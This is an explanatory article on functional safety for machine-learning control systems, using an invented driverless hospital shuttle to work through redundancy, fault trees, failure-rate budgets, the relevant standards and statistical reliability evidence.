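# Safety engineering of machine-learning control systems: redundancy, failure-rate targets, supervisory software and fallback

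## How safety engineers think about parts that fail

Safety engineering aims to keep machines from harming people, including when parts fail. Engineers developed its methods for valves, relays, sensors and processors, which come with a written specification and often years of records on how frequently they break. Engineers of road vehicles, aircraft, robots and industrial plants now also build learned components into their control systems. These are parts whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network (a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values) that detects pedestrians in camera images.

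In many situations a trained network drives better than hand-written code, yet nobody can show that it is as reliable as a brake valve. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), learning methods can discover highly effective controllers for complex systems, but relying on them may lead to unstable behaviour and crashes. The study found that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because they rest on statistical assumptions that discount rare events. Manufacturers still have to show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human under the global rules for driverless vehicles that a UN forum approved in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

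### Hazards, faults and failures

Engineers begin with hazards, which are situations that can lead to harm, such as a vehicle rolling towards an occupied crossing. For each hazard, they estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, choose safeguards, and write down what each safeguard has to do. They then need to define what counts as a safeguard failing.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles built to carry passengers or goods in the European Union, defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a failure, and a failure as the termination of an intended behaviour because of a fault. An amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), kept both definitions. Lundteigen and Rausand's lecture slides, *Failures and Failure Classification*, put the failure first, defining it as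 an event and the fault as the state in which that event leaves the part. Both usages apply when parts sit inside larger parts. A cracked seal is a fault that makes a valve stick, which is a failure, and the stuck valve is then a fault in the braking system.

Whether something counts as a failure depends on a written requirement. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a shutdown valve that has to close within 15 seconds. If the valve was designed to close in 10 seconds but takes 14, this is only an error, because it missed the target but still met the requirement, whereas taking 16 seconds is a failure. If the valve closes when it isn't supposed to, production stops and nobody gets hurt, so engineers class this as a safe failure. Not closing when needed is a dangerous failure, because it can lead to harm if nothing else intervenes. This kind of failure is also usually hidden, since the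 valve is normally open and nobody learns that it is stuck until a test or an emergency.

Learned components are already difficult to specify, because it is hard to say what the equivalent of "15 seconds" would be for a network that finds pedestrians. The National Academies point out that it is not clear how to specify that an image contains a car. In practice the training examples serve as the specification, and they are always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs.

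A failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour of operation. Engineers split it into a rate for safe failures and a rate for dangerous ones. Safety calculations depend mainly on the dangerous failures, so "failure rate" here means the dangerous rate unless otherwise stated. For example, if a brake valve has a rate of one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour, then a hundred vehicles with one such valve each, each running 3,000 hours a year, accumulate 300,000 valve-hours, and their operator should expect about three dangerous failures a year. Designers compare these rates with numerical targets for the whole vehicle. Lundteigen and Rausand observe that parts in operation often fail more frequently than their manufacturers suggest. Manufacturers count mainly random hardware failures during a part's useful life, while users also see failures caused by wear and uncorrected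 design mistakes.

### Random and systematic failures

IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, classifies failures by cause. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware, such as a worn seal or a cracked solder joint. Engineers cannot predict a single random failure but may be able to predict the rate, which makes probabilistic calculation possible, according to the IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*. A systematic failure has a deterministic cause, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can eliminate it. The boundary between the two is not always clear. In *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Morgan (2018) called the definition of random hardware failure incomplete and gave the example of stray photons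 that disturb a bit in memory, which seem random although no part has worn out.

A systematic failure requires a mistake that somebody made earlier and a condition that triggers the failure. The mistake may sit in a product for years, and the failure occurs each time the condition arises until someone corrects the mistake. Lundteigen and Rausand concede that if the triggering condition arises at random, one can argue that the systematic failures occur at random too. This argument is the main basis on which one could assign a failure rate to a learned component.

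How much redundancy helps depends on this distinction. Redundancy means fitting more than one part for the same job, so that a second part can take over when the first fails. Using identical copies works well against random failures. If two of the illustrative valves wear independently, the chance that both fail within the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or one in ten billion. But if the designer chose a seal that hardens below minus 20 degrees, the first night that cold stops both valves. Given that one has failed, the chance that the other has failed is then close to one. The probabilities can be multiplied only when the failures are independent.

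The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996 shows the same thing in software. The launcher carried two inertial reference systems, units that measure attitude and movement, with identical hardware and software. One was active and the other ran on standby. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the cause was an error in the software, which was practically the same as on Ariane 4, when it tried to convert a value called the horizontal bias from a floating-point number to an integer. Engineers had found seven variables at risk of such an error and protected four. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected to limit the processor's workload, reasoning that physical limits or a large margin would keep the values in range. That reasoning was wrong for the horizontal bias, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane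 5's trajectory out of the units' specification.

That specification also required each unit to shut down its processor after any error of this kind. According to BTW Media, the standby unit stopped first, and the active unit stopped about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. Neither unit's hardware had failed. Shutting down is sensible when a chip breaks and a working backup is available, and the Inquiry Board traced the decision to the programme's culture of addressing only random hardware failures. The Board believed the computers could have kept supplying their best estimates of the rocket's attitude. It also recommended that engineers presume software is faulty until the best accepted methods can show it is correct.

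A learned component is much more like the Ariane software than the valve. Every vehicle in a fleet carries the same trained values, so if the network misses a wheelchair user against a low sun, a second copy with the same view misses the same person. The mistake is also harder to find. The Ariane investigators could point to one conversion in the source code, whereas a network's mistake may be a pattern it learned from the training images. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background.

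### Stopping safely and carrying on

Parts will fail, so designers decide in advance what the machine should do when that happens. In a fail-safe design, the failure itself triggers the protection. The idea comes from late nineteenth-century railway signalling, where, according to IEEE's *Fail-safe Systems*, a broken wire or failed relay caused the signal to show "stop". This works because a train can safely stop. Redundancy alone makes failure of the whole system less likely, but it doesn't ensure a safe outcome if the backup fails too.

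An aircraft cannot safely stop in mid-air, so its designers need fail-operational systems, which keep working after a failure. Flight control surfaces, for example, must keep working even if the electronics fail. Law Insider's *Fail-operational flight control system definition* defines such a system in aviation as one that can still complete the approach, flare and landing automatically after a failure below the alert height, a set height above the runway. The Ariane specification was also wrong to require a shutdown, because the rocket could not stop safely.

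Cars used to be in the same category as trains. For a long time the safe state of a car's electronics was "off", as Fraunhofer IIS/EAS's *Newsletter 04/2020* (2020) explains, because the driver could still control the vehicle mechanically or hydraulically. Without a driver, switching everything off at speed leaves nobody in control, so the vehicle needs some working parts even to stop. Schorn's *Fail-operational strategies* (2021) describes the resulting requirement that, after a single failure, certain systems remain operational long enough to hand over to a human or bring the vehicle into a safe state.

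### A driverless shuttle

An invented shuttle, with invented numbers, serves as an example of this arrangement. It carries twelve passengers around a hospital campus and the neighbouring streets at up to 25 km/h. Cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses) observe the road. A learned component drives by proposing a path. A supervisor, which is software outside the learned component, checks the path and can overrule it. A fallback controller can brake the shuttle to a stop. The shuttle has two braking systems, two computing systems and two power supplies.

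In a 2025 review from the University of York, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli describe an autonomous system as a chain of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting.

1. The cameras deliver images and the lidar delivers a cloud of distance measurements. Ahead are a parked van and a cyclist.
2. The learned component turns these data into objects with positions and likely movements, and proposes a path: a line around the van, with a speed at each point, for the next five seconds.
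3. The supervisor tests the path. It checks that the line stays on the mapped road, that it keeps a minimum distance from everything the lidar has measured, and that the shuttle could still brake to a stop if the next path turned out to be bad.
4. If the path passes, the computer sends it to the steering and the brakes, and a tenth of a second later a new path takes its place. If it does not pass, the supervisor switches to the fallback controller, under a rule whose design is a problem of its own.
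5. The fallback controller brakes until the shuttle stands still. This is the minimal risk condition, which the European Commission defines as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash".

Once the brakes act, step 5 takes about 2.3 seconds and 8 metres from 25 km/h, at a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared. The second computer, power supply and brake circuit have to keep working for at least that long, while an aircraft's backup may have to work for a whole landing.

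Each step can go wrong, sometimes without anything breaking. A lidar cable may come loose, which is a hardware failure. A programmer may have typed the wrong minimum distance into the supervisor, which is a systematic failure. Or the learned component may place the cyclist a metre too far to the left while all the hardware and code work as intended. The EU regulation uses "functional safety" for hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and "operational safety" for hazards that arise without any system fault, from a missed or false detection, from fog or glare, or from foreseeable misuse. Either kind of hazard can injure the cyclist, so an analysis of the whole shuttle has to count the position error as a dangerous failure along with the loose cable.

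If one computer burns out, the other can run the same learned component and carry on. But the second computer doesn't help when the learned component misplaces the cyclist, because it makes the same error when given the same images. The shuttle then depends on the supervisor, which analyzes the lidar measurements by a different method but still shares the lidar.

### Leaving the design domain and leaving the training data

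Safety claims about the shuttle hold only under stated conditions, which are called its operational design domain. According to the law firm Sidley's summary, the draft UN rules require manufacturers to describe this domain by its geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. The shuttle's domain might be a set of mapped streets in daylight, without snow.

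An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data used to train the learned component. This differs from an input outside the design domain, though the two are easily confused because developers collect training data with that domain in mind. The data never match the domain exactly, and Hodge and colleagues draw the mismatch as nested regions. The largest holds everything a system could ever encounter. Inside it is the design domain, and inside that is the smaller region that the trained model covers adequately.

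Their example is a traffic-sign detector in a vehicle for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the design domain, while a rare sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the domain but outside what the model covers. Suppose the shuttle is on its own route on a dry morning and encounters a sign warning of migrating toads. The shuttle's position, the time of day and the weather all confirm that it is within its domain, but the sign is unlike nearly everything in the training images.

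Hodge and colleagues also include pockets within the area that the model should cover. These pockets arise in training, when developers choose the settings that give the highest overall score and the resulting model has not learned one particular sign. Hodge and colleagues count these pockets as out-of-distribution with respect to the model. Under the narrower definition, an input unlike the training data, the model's errors there are mistakes on familiar inputs, and a detector that compares new images with the training images would not be expected to flag them.

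The shuttle can also leave its domain while its inputs still resemble the training data. If a positioning error takes it one street beyond its map, the new street may look like all the others, and the learned component may drive along it well. But nobody has assessed that street, and the safety argument does not cover it. Hardware faults can push inputs away from the training data even while the shuttle stays within its domain. Hodge and colleagues list blurred camera images and sensor mountings that degrade and vibrate, so a random failure in a bracket may cause the network to receive unfamiliar images.

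The two departures need separate checks, because a new object can appear while the system is still within its domain. The shuttle can pass every test of place, light and weather while a delivery robot of a type first built after training ended crosses the road in front of it. For a system restricted to motorways in daytime and good weather, the National Academies suggest checking location with satellite positioning, and light, fog and rain with computer vision. They warn that errors in the vision part become errors in the domain check. A check for novel objects can also fail, because networks learn only the features that their training task requires. A new object that differs from the known ones in some other respect may not be detected as new.

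## Dividing a failure-rate target among components

A safety target applies to a whole vehicle, so engineers have to work out how often each part they design or buy can fail without the vehicle missing its target. For the hospital shuttle, the illustrative target is 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or one in ten million hours. At that rate, a hundred such shuttles, each running 3,000 hours a year, would average one dangerous failure about every 33 years.

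### Adding and multiplying

Engineers usually divide the target by drawing a fault tree, a diagram that starts from one unwanted event and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories devised the method in 1962 for the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. For the shuttle, the unwanted event might be hitting someone it should have avoided. Branches lead from that event to failures in the brakes, the steering, the computers, the power supply and the driving decisions. Each branch divides further until it reaches parts whose failure rates the engineers know.

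Branches meet at gates, and at an OR gate any one of the causes is enough to produce the failure. If two independent causes have probabilities p and q of occurring in a given hour, the chance that at least one occurs is p + q − pq. When p and q are both 10⁻⁵, the last term is only 10⁻¹⁰, so engineers ignore it and add the two rates. The same rule applies to parts in series, where the system fails if any one part fails. If the shuttle's steering needs a sensor, a controller and a motor, and each fails at 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, the steering fails at about 9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

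At an AND gate, all the causes must be present together, so the probabilities of independent causes multiply. Two hourly failure rates can't be combined this way, because their product has units of per hour squared. Engineers therefore multiply the failure rate of one part by the probability that the other is already out of action when the first fails. If the main brake circuit fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour and the reserve circuit is out of action a thousandth of the time, the shuttle loses its brakes at a rate of 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. The true rate may be far higher if the two circuits can fail from a shared cause.

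### Self-tests and inspection intervals

How long a broken reserve circuit stays out of action depends on how soon somebody notices the fault. Suppose that each of the shuttle's two brake circuits has one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, which stays hidden until the next inspection. Call the failure rate λ and the hours between inspections T. The chance that a circuit is broken rises from zero just after an inspection to about λT just before the next one, so the average is λT/2. Either circuit can fail while the other is already broken, so the shuttle loses both at a rate of 2 × λ × λT/2, which is λ²T.

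With an inspection every 1,000 hours, this comes to 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the brakes alone use up the target for the whole shuttle. With the same valves, inspecting every 100 hours lowers the rate to 10⁻⁸, and testing the brakes before each ten-hour shift lowers it to 10⁻⁹.

Automatic self-tests have a similar effect. If the electronics detect 90 percent of circuit failures immediately and stop the shuttle, each circuit has only 10⁻⁶ hidden failures per hour. An inspection every 1,000 hours is then enough to achieve a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour.

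This formula doesn't apply to a learned component's mistakes, because it assumes that the part works after each inspection and may break before the next one. For example, a network that fails to detect wheelchair users against a low sun has had this weakness since training, and self-tests of its processor and memory won't reveal it, however often they run.

### Targets in the main standards

IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for functions that protect people. Engineers estimate the risk without the protective function and compare it with the risk they can tolerate. Each additional factor of ten between the two risks raises the required level by about one. Each level has one range of failure targets for functions that work continuously or frequently, and another for functions that act only on rare demands.

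| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

Carmakers use ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Its automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run from A to D, with D the strictest. The level depends on how severe the harm would be, how much of the time the vehicle is in a situation where it could occur, and whether the driver or others could still prevent it. For random hardware failures, the target is below 10⁻⁸ per hour at level D and below 10⁻⁷ at levels C and B, while level A has no numerical target. These figures apply to each safety goal, such as "the vehicle must not lose its brakes". At level D, failures that violate the goal directly and that no safety mechanism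 catches may also make up at most 1 percent of the total failure rate of the safety-related hardware.

The best-known failure-rate target comes from aviation. Under *AC 25.1309-1*, an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the average probability of a catastrophic failure condition may be at most 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per flight hour. According to the training company Sassofia (2024), such a condition would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. Regulators started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of these accidents to the aircraft's systems, which gave 10⁻⁷. They then divided this rate among about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions that they assumed an aircraft has, which gave 10⁻⁹ for each.

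Aviation regulators expect more than a design that meets a numerical failure-rate target. *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European text, lists redundancy as one of several principles of fail-safe design and states that designers usually need to combine two or more of them.

### Splitting a strict requirement

ISO 26262 allows decomposition, in which designers split a strict requirement between two independent elements so that each needs less rigorous development. A level D requirement can be split into levels B and B, C and A, or D and QM. QM stands for quality management and means ordinary good practice without special safety measures. If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the levels of the two elements always add up to the original level, much as exponents add when probabilities are multiplied.

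Designers of a vehicle like the shuttle could apply the last of these splits by developing the supervisor and fallback controller to level D and leaving the learned driver at QM. The learned driver would then need no safety evidence of its own, which is convenient because such evidence is hard to produce.

But decomposition is allowed only if each element can fulfil the requirement without the other and the designers show that no single cause can make both fail. Any part that the two elements share keeps the original level. In the shuttle, that includes the lidar, which both the learned driver and the supervisor use. Decomposition also leaves the hardware target unchanged, so two level B elements together must still stay below 10⁻⁸ per hour.

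### The shuttle's budget

All the figures in the shuttle's budget are illustrative. Braking, steering, computing and power each receive 10⁻⁸ per hour, the limit that ISO 26262 sets for a level D goal. Losing any one of them is dangerous, so their shares are added together.

| Cause | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| Braking | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Steering | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Computing | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Power | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
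| Wrong driving decisions | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Whole shuttle | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |

A wrong driving decision harms someone only if the learned driver makes a dangerous error and the supervisor and fallback controller fail to prevent the harm, so the two events combine through an AND gate. If the learned driver makes one dangerous error in 1,000 hours, the supervisor and fallback controller can fail on at most 6 in 100,000 demands to meet the target of 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour (6 × 10⁻⁸ / 10⁻³ = 6 × 10⁻⁵).

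The supervisor and the fallback controller have to share this allowance. The supervisor has to notice the error, and the fallback controller has to stop the shuttle in time. The protection fails if either one fails, so their failure probabilities add. If the fallback controller fails on 1 demand in 100,000, the supervisor may miss 5 in 100,000. Its coverage, the share of dangerous errors that it detects in time, would have to be at least 99.995 percent.

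This is a severe requirement. IEC 61508 uses the per-demand column only for functions with at most one demand a year, and each shuttle would produce about three, so the protection would formally fall under the hourly column, where 6 × 10⁻⁸ is SIL 3. But that column suits a relay that breaks and stays broken until someone repairs it. A supervisor can be in working order and still misjudge one situation in 20,000, which a probability per demand describes better. A probability of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per demand falls in the band for SIL 4, the strictest level in the standard.

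The result also depends heavily on the assumed error rate of the learned driver.

| Learned driver's dangerous errors | Failures allowed for supervisor and fallback |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 hours | 6 in 1,000,000 demands |
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 6 in 100,000 demands |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 6 in 10,000 demands |

If the engineers' estimate of the learned driver's error rate is off by a factor of ten, so is the requirement on its protection. At one error in 100 hours, the protection would need a lower probability of failure than the SIL 4 band covers. The division also assumes that the protection has a 6 × 10⁻⁵ chance of failing on the demands that the learned driver creates. If the driver's errors cluster in scenes that are also hard for the supervisor, a figure measured on easier scenes is too optimistic.

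### Software has no failure rate in these standards

The 10⁻⁸ for computing covers broken processors and memory chips but not programming errors, because the standards generally give no failure rate for software. The reason is partly historical. According to the ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence* (TR 5469, 2024), engineers concentrated on random failures when safety functions consisted only of hardware, and shifted their attention to systematic failures as software took over these functions.

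For software, a higher SIL or ASIL means stricter methods. Developers write more exact requirements, trace each one to the code that implements it, test more thoroughly and have more independent people check the work. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, explained this reliance on methods when Airbus objected to a proposed change in its guidance and disputed that a development assurance level is a safety objective. EASA replied that, for development errors, an objective such as "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the development process, for example Level A. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) names the process EASA accepts for airborne software, but manufacturers may propose another method if it ensures equivalent software safety.

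An obvious weakness of this approach is that nobody can convert Level A into errors per hour, and a program may earn a SIL 3 label merely because its developers followed the SIL 3 process. Still, the process gives a reason for confidence in conventional code. For example, if the shuttle must keep 1.5 metres from pedestrians, a reviewer can find and check the lines that enforce this requirement.

A trained model offers no such lines. TR 5469 is also available as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an identical national edition, which lists several reasons why the usual checks fail:

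- Developers have no individual requirements to trace, since the training data serve as the specification.
- Data that developers add to reduce one risk can also change how the model behaves with respect to other risks. In conventional software, engineers usually design safeguards so that they can verify each one separately.
- The structure of the model doesn't correspond to the structure of the problem, so many established software tests lose their value.

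Code coverage illustrates the last difficulty. Tests that run every line of a conventional program have exercised every rule the programmer wrote. But a single photograph can run nearly every line of a typical neural network's code, because the program performs the same kinds of multiplication and addition for any image. The network's ability to recognize pedestrians depends on its learned values, which line coverage does not measure.

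Existing standards apply to some of the software around the model. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, developers can review the C++ libraries that carry out a network's calculations like any other code. The shuttle's developers could therefore show that its computer runs the network correctly and still know little about how well the network drives. The rate of 10⁻³ in the budget has to come from evidence about the network's driving, and how well such a rate can be measured is a separate problem.

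The supervisor raises a similar problem even though it is conventional software. Rigorous development can show that it correctly enforces a minimum distance from everything the lidar has measured, but this doesn't show that the rule catches 99.995 percent of the learned driver's dangerous errors.

### Hazards with nothing broken

Suppose a pedestrian in a black coat crosses in front of the shuttle on a wet evening, and the network classifies the road as empty even though every part is working as designed. A fault tree that covers only broken parts has no branch for this accident, so the failure rate calculated from the tree doesn't include it.

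ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers such hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality". They stem from a functional insufficiency, meaning that the specification is incomplete or the system's performance is too limited for the task. Like a systematic failure, an insufficiency is harmless until a triggering condition arises, such as dark clothing on a wet evening. Unlike a systematic failure, it can exist in a system that fully meets its written specification.

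Engineers could add a box labelled "network misses pedestrian" to the fault tree, as the shuttle's budget does with its line for wrong driving decisions, but they would still need a failure rate for it. A valve's failure rate comes from records of similar valves in similar use, while the network's depends on how often the shuttle encounters difficult scenes. The network's rate can therefore change when the shuttle moves to a street with more cyclists, even if all its parts stay the same.

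The team would also have to identify combinations of normal events that can cause a failure. Rain, dusk and black coats don't appear on any list of component failures, and each may be harmless alone. Fault trees can include normal events as conditions, so a team that knows about a combination can add it. If nobody has thought of the combination, the tree omits it and its contribution to the total is counted as zero.

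Under ISO 21448, developers therefore search for triggering conditions by analysis and testing. When they find one, they improve the system or restrict its use. They might, for example, keep the shuttle off a west-facing street during the last hour before sunset. They then have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from conditions they have not discovered.

Wrong driving decisions account for 60 percent of the shuttle's allowed risk, so component failure rates are unreliable for most of that risk.

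### Guidance on learned components

According to ISO/IEC, mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it. TR 5469 is meant to help developers with this gap, but it describes methods and sets no binding requirements. It assumes that a system must be equally safe whether or not it contains AI, so the shuttle's target would not be loosened because a neural network drives it.

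The Bureau of Indian Standards text sorts AI technology into three classes. For Class I, existing safety standards are sufficient. For Class II, they are only partly sufficient, but developers can use additional methods to cover what the standards don't. For Class III, nobody yet knows a set of properties and methods that would reduce the risk enough. Deep learning models are more likely to belong in Class II or III than in Class I.

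A second scale describes what the technology does. Level A covers AI inside a safety-related system, level B covers AI that engineers use only during development, and level C covers AI that is not part of a safety function but can affect it indirectly. Level D covers AI that is separated from the safety function so well that it cannot affect it. The scheme allows a system to keep learning during operation only at level D.

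The shuttle's learned driver is hard to place on this scale. It changes the number of demands on the supervisor, and an AI technique that does this to a safety system is one example of level C. But level C is also meant for techniques whose failure is not critical to the acceptable risk, and the shuttle misses its target if the driver errs ten times as often as assumed in the budget. The driver's error rate would be irrelevant only if the protection were almost perfect. If the driver erred once a minute, the supervisor and fallback controller could fail only once in a billion demands.

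TR 5469 also offers some support for giving learned components numerical targets. Where developers cannot prove that a core function is correct, they can derive an acceptable failure rate from the goal for the whole system, as in the shuttle's budget, and justify it with evidence. But the Bureau of Indian Standards text describes extending the statistical assumptions behind hardware failure rates to AI as a relatively novel approach. It also cautions that tests give a statistical confidence interval for the error rate, not a hard upper bound, and that the interval holds only if the test data resemble what the system encounters in use.

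For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), a specification numbered PAS 8800, extends two existing standards to AI. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a flipped bit in the shuttle's memory that corrupts the network's calculation, and ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, such as the missed pedestrian in the black coat. The insufficiency is likely to be the larger problem, since research cited in TR 5469 found that deep networks are not very vulnerable to random memory errors of this kind.

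PAS 8800 covers both AI that performs a vehicle function and AI that serves as a safety mechanism, so it would also apply to a learned supervisor. But ISO considers it impossible to give detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk, because applications vary so much and the technology changes so quickly. Manufacturers have to build a separate safety argument for each project. This avoids false precision, but two manufacturers can comply with very different evidence, and a buyer cannot infer a failure rate from compliance.

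In aviation, EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning proposes extending development assurance to "learning assurance", which covers the choice of data, the training process and the evidence that a model performs well on new inputs. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have worked together on ARP6983/ED-324, a development process for machine learning in aircraft. Another aviation standard, ASTM F3269, instead places a simpler monitor around a function that is hard to assure.

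ISO and IEC are also preparing TS 22440, a successor to TR 5469. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing it, according to BSI, the British standards body. An earlier project to put everything into one document was deleted on 6 May 2024, according to ISS, the Serbian standards institute. The new series has three parts. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, describes part 1 as requirements for use with existing functional safety standards and part 2 as guidance, and dates the start of both projects to February 2025. Part 3 contains examples and was still a committee draft when its voting and comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISS's *Artificial intelligence*.

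## What a failure rate means for a learned component

The shuttle's budget uses an assumed rate of one dangerous error per 1,000 hours for the learned driver. The driver's errors are systematic, but the situations that trigger them arise unpredictably. For this reason, Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, considers the same probabilistic measures appropriate for software as for hardware that wears out.

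In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015), Ladkin and Littlewood find it odd that IEC 61508 sets a reliability target for a safety function but doesn't require anyone to demonstrate that the function's software meets it. They think such demonstrations should be routine, though they know of very few.

### From errors per image to dangerous failures per hour

Developers usually report a network's error as a percentage of a test set, which is made up of labelled images that they kept out of training. If the shuttle's pedestrian detector is wrong on 1 percent of its test images and makes 30 predictions a second, or 108,000 an hour, then at that error rate about 1,080 predictions an hour would be wrong, or one every 3.3 seconds. Most of these errors would not be dangerous, because they last for only an image or two or concern somebody on the far pavement, so the detector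 could still meet the target of one dangerous failure in 1,000 hours.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, gives the simplest conversion. If each input has the same probability p of causing a failure, and the system handles K inputs an hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − e^(−Kpt). In their example, a program handles 10 inputs a second and is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a 10-hour mission, which requires a p of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. For the shuttle's driver, one failure in 1,000 hours corresponds to a p of about 9 × 10⁻⁹ per image, which is far too low to measure with a test set of a million images.

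This formula assumes that the inputs are independent, but successive video images are not. Two images taken a thirtieth of a second apart show nearly the same scene, so a network that misses a pedestrian in one will probably miss her in the next. If errors were independent and occurred in 1 percent of images, the chance of missing her 30 times in a row would be 10⁻⁶⁰, but a lasting cause such as glare could produce 30 consecutive misses every few hours.

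A better conversion therefore groups errors into runs. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of the shuttle. At 25 km/h the shuttle needs 8 metres to brake and covers the other 7 metres in about one second, so the detector can miss her in about 30 consecutive images before a collision becomes unavoidable. All the numbers in the following table are illustrative.

| Step | Result per hour | Data needed |
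|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of 108,000 images are wrong | 1,080 wrong images | Labelled images in the proportions that occur on the route |
| An average run lasts 4 images | 270 runs | Continuous labelled video |
| 1 run in 900 lasts over a second | 0.3 long runs | Enough video to contain many long runs |
| 1 long run in 300 would end in a collision | 0.001 dangerous failures | Positions of people, and a reconstruction of what the shuttle would have done |

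A test set of separate images covers only the first step. If 1 run in 90 lasted over a second instead of 1 in 900, the dangerous failure rate would be ten times higher with the same test-set error. A new model could also halve the test-set error without being any safer if it eliminated only short runs.

The final step is difficult because somebody usually intervenes during a test. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary. Assessors have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, including how other road users would have reacted, and the answer depends on the model they use. Salako and Muhammad also acknowledge that their examples don't yet provide a calibrated way to convert errors per classification into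 the safety of the whole vehicle.

### The same model in more fog

Suppose the learned driver makes one dangerous error per 2,000 hours in clear weather and one per 20 hours in fog. If 1 percent of the shuttle's hours are foggy, its overall rate is 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 0.001 per hour. In a winter with fog in 5 percent of hours, the rate is about 0.003. The network is the same, but its failure rate has tripled, so the supervisor's allowance shrinks to a third of what it was.

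A failure rate therefore depends on both the model and its inputs. Littlewood writes that when people speak of the reliability of any software product, they mean its reliability in a particular environment. He adds that engineers cannot use the usual reliability models to predict a program's failures on one selection of inputs from tests on another.

Training makes learned components especially sensitive to such changes. According to the National Academies, statistical learning achieves a low overall error by accepting worse performance on rare cases to do better on common ones. Error rates increase when the rare cases become more common. This often happens when a hospital uses a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital with very different patients. The study also found that learned components have significant error rates because sensors capture the surroundings incompletely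 and the methods are inherently statistical. Fog could cause both problems for the shuttle, since it hides pedestrians and may be scarce in the training data.

The National Academies recommend that developers divide the operational design domain into scenarios and set an accuracy target for each. Because training examples serve as the specification, developers would have to specify how much data each learned component needs and how that data must vary. For the shuttle, they might require a certain number of hours of data recorded in fog, with pedestrians at different distances and in different clothing. The study concludes that developers must redesign learned components to maintain verified accuracy throughout the domain. With a separate failure rate for fog, the shuttle's engineers could at least recalculate the overall rate when the weather changes.

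However, no list of scenarios will be complete. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares training data to a sample of a million lottery tickets, which would be unlikely to include a grand prize. Road traffic contains a huge number of rare situations, each probably missing from the data, and their combined risk is too large to ignore. Some are unusual combinations of ordinary things. For example, a vehicle has to behave differently when a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign than when a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a loose pole.

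Conventional software also contains many faults that rarely cause failures. Littlewood cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation.

### How many failure-free hours are enough?

Engineers can avoid converting images to hours by letting the shuttle drive and counting its dangerous failures. Suppose it drives for n hours without one. If its true failure rate is λ per hour, the probability of this result is e^(−λn). Setting this probability to 5 percent gives the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the test. Then λn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 99 percent confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

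A 95 percent confidence level means that a system whose failure rate is above the bound would pass the test at most 5 percent of the time. It does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that the rate is below the bound, because that probability also depends on what engineers believed before the test.

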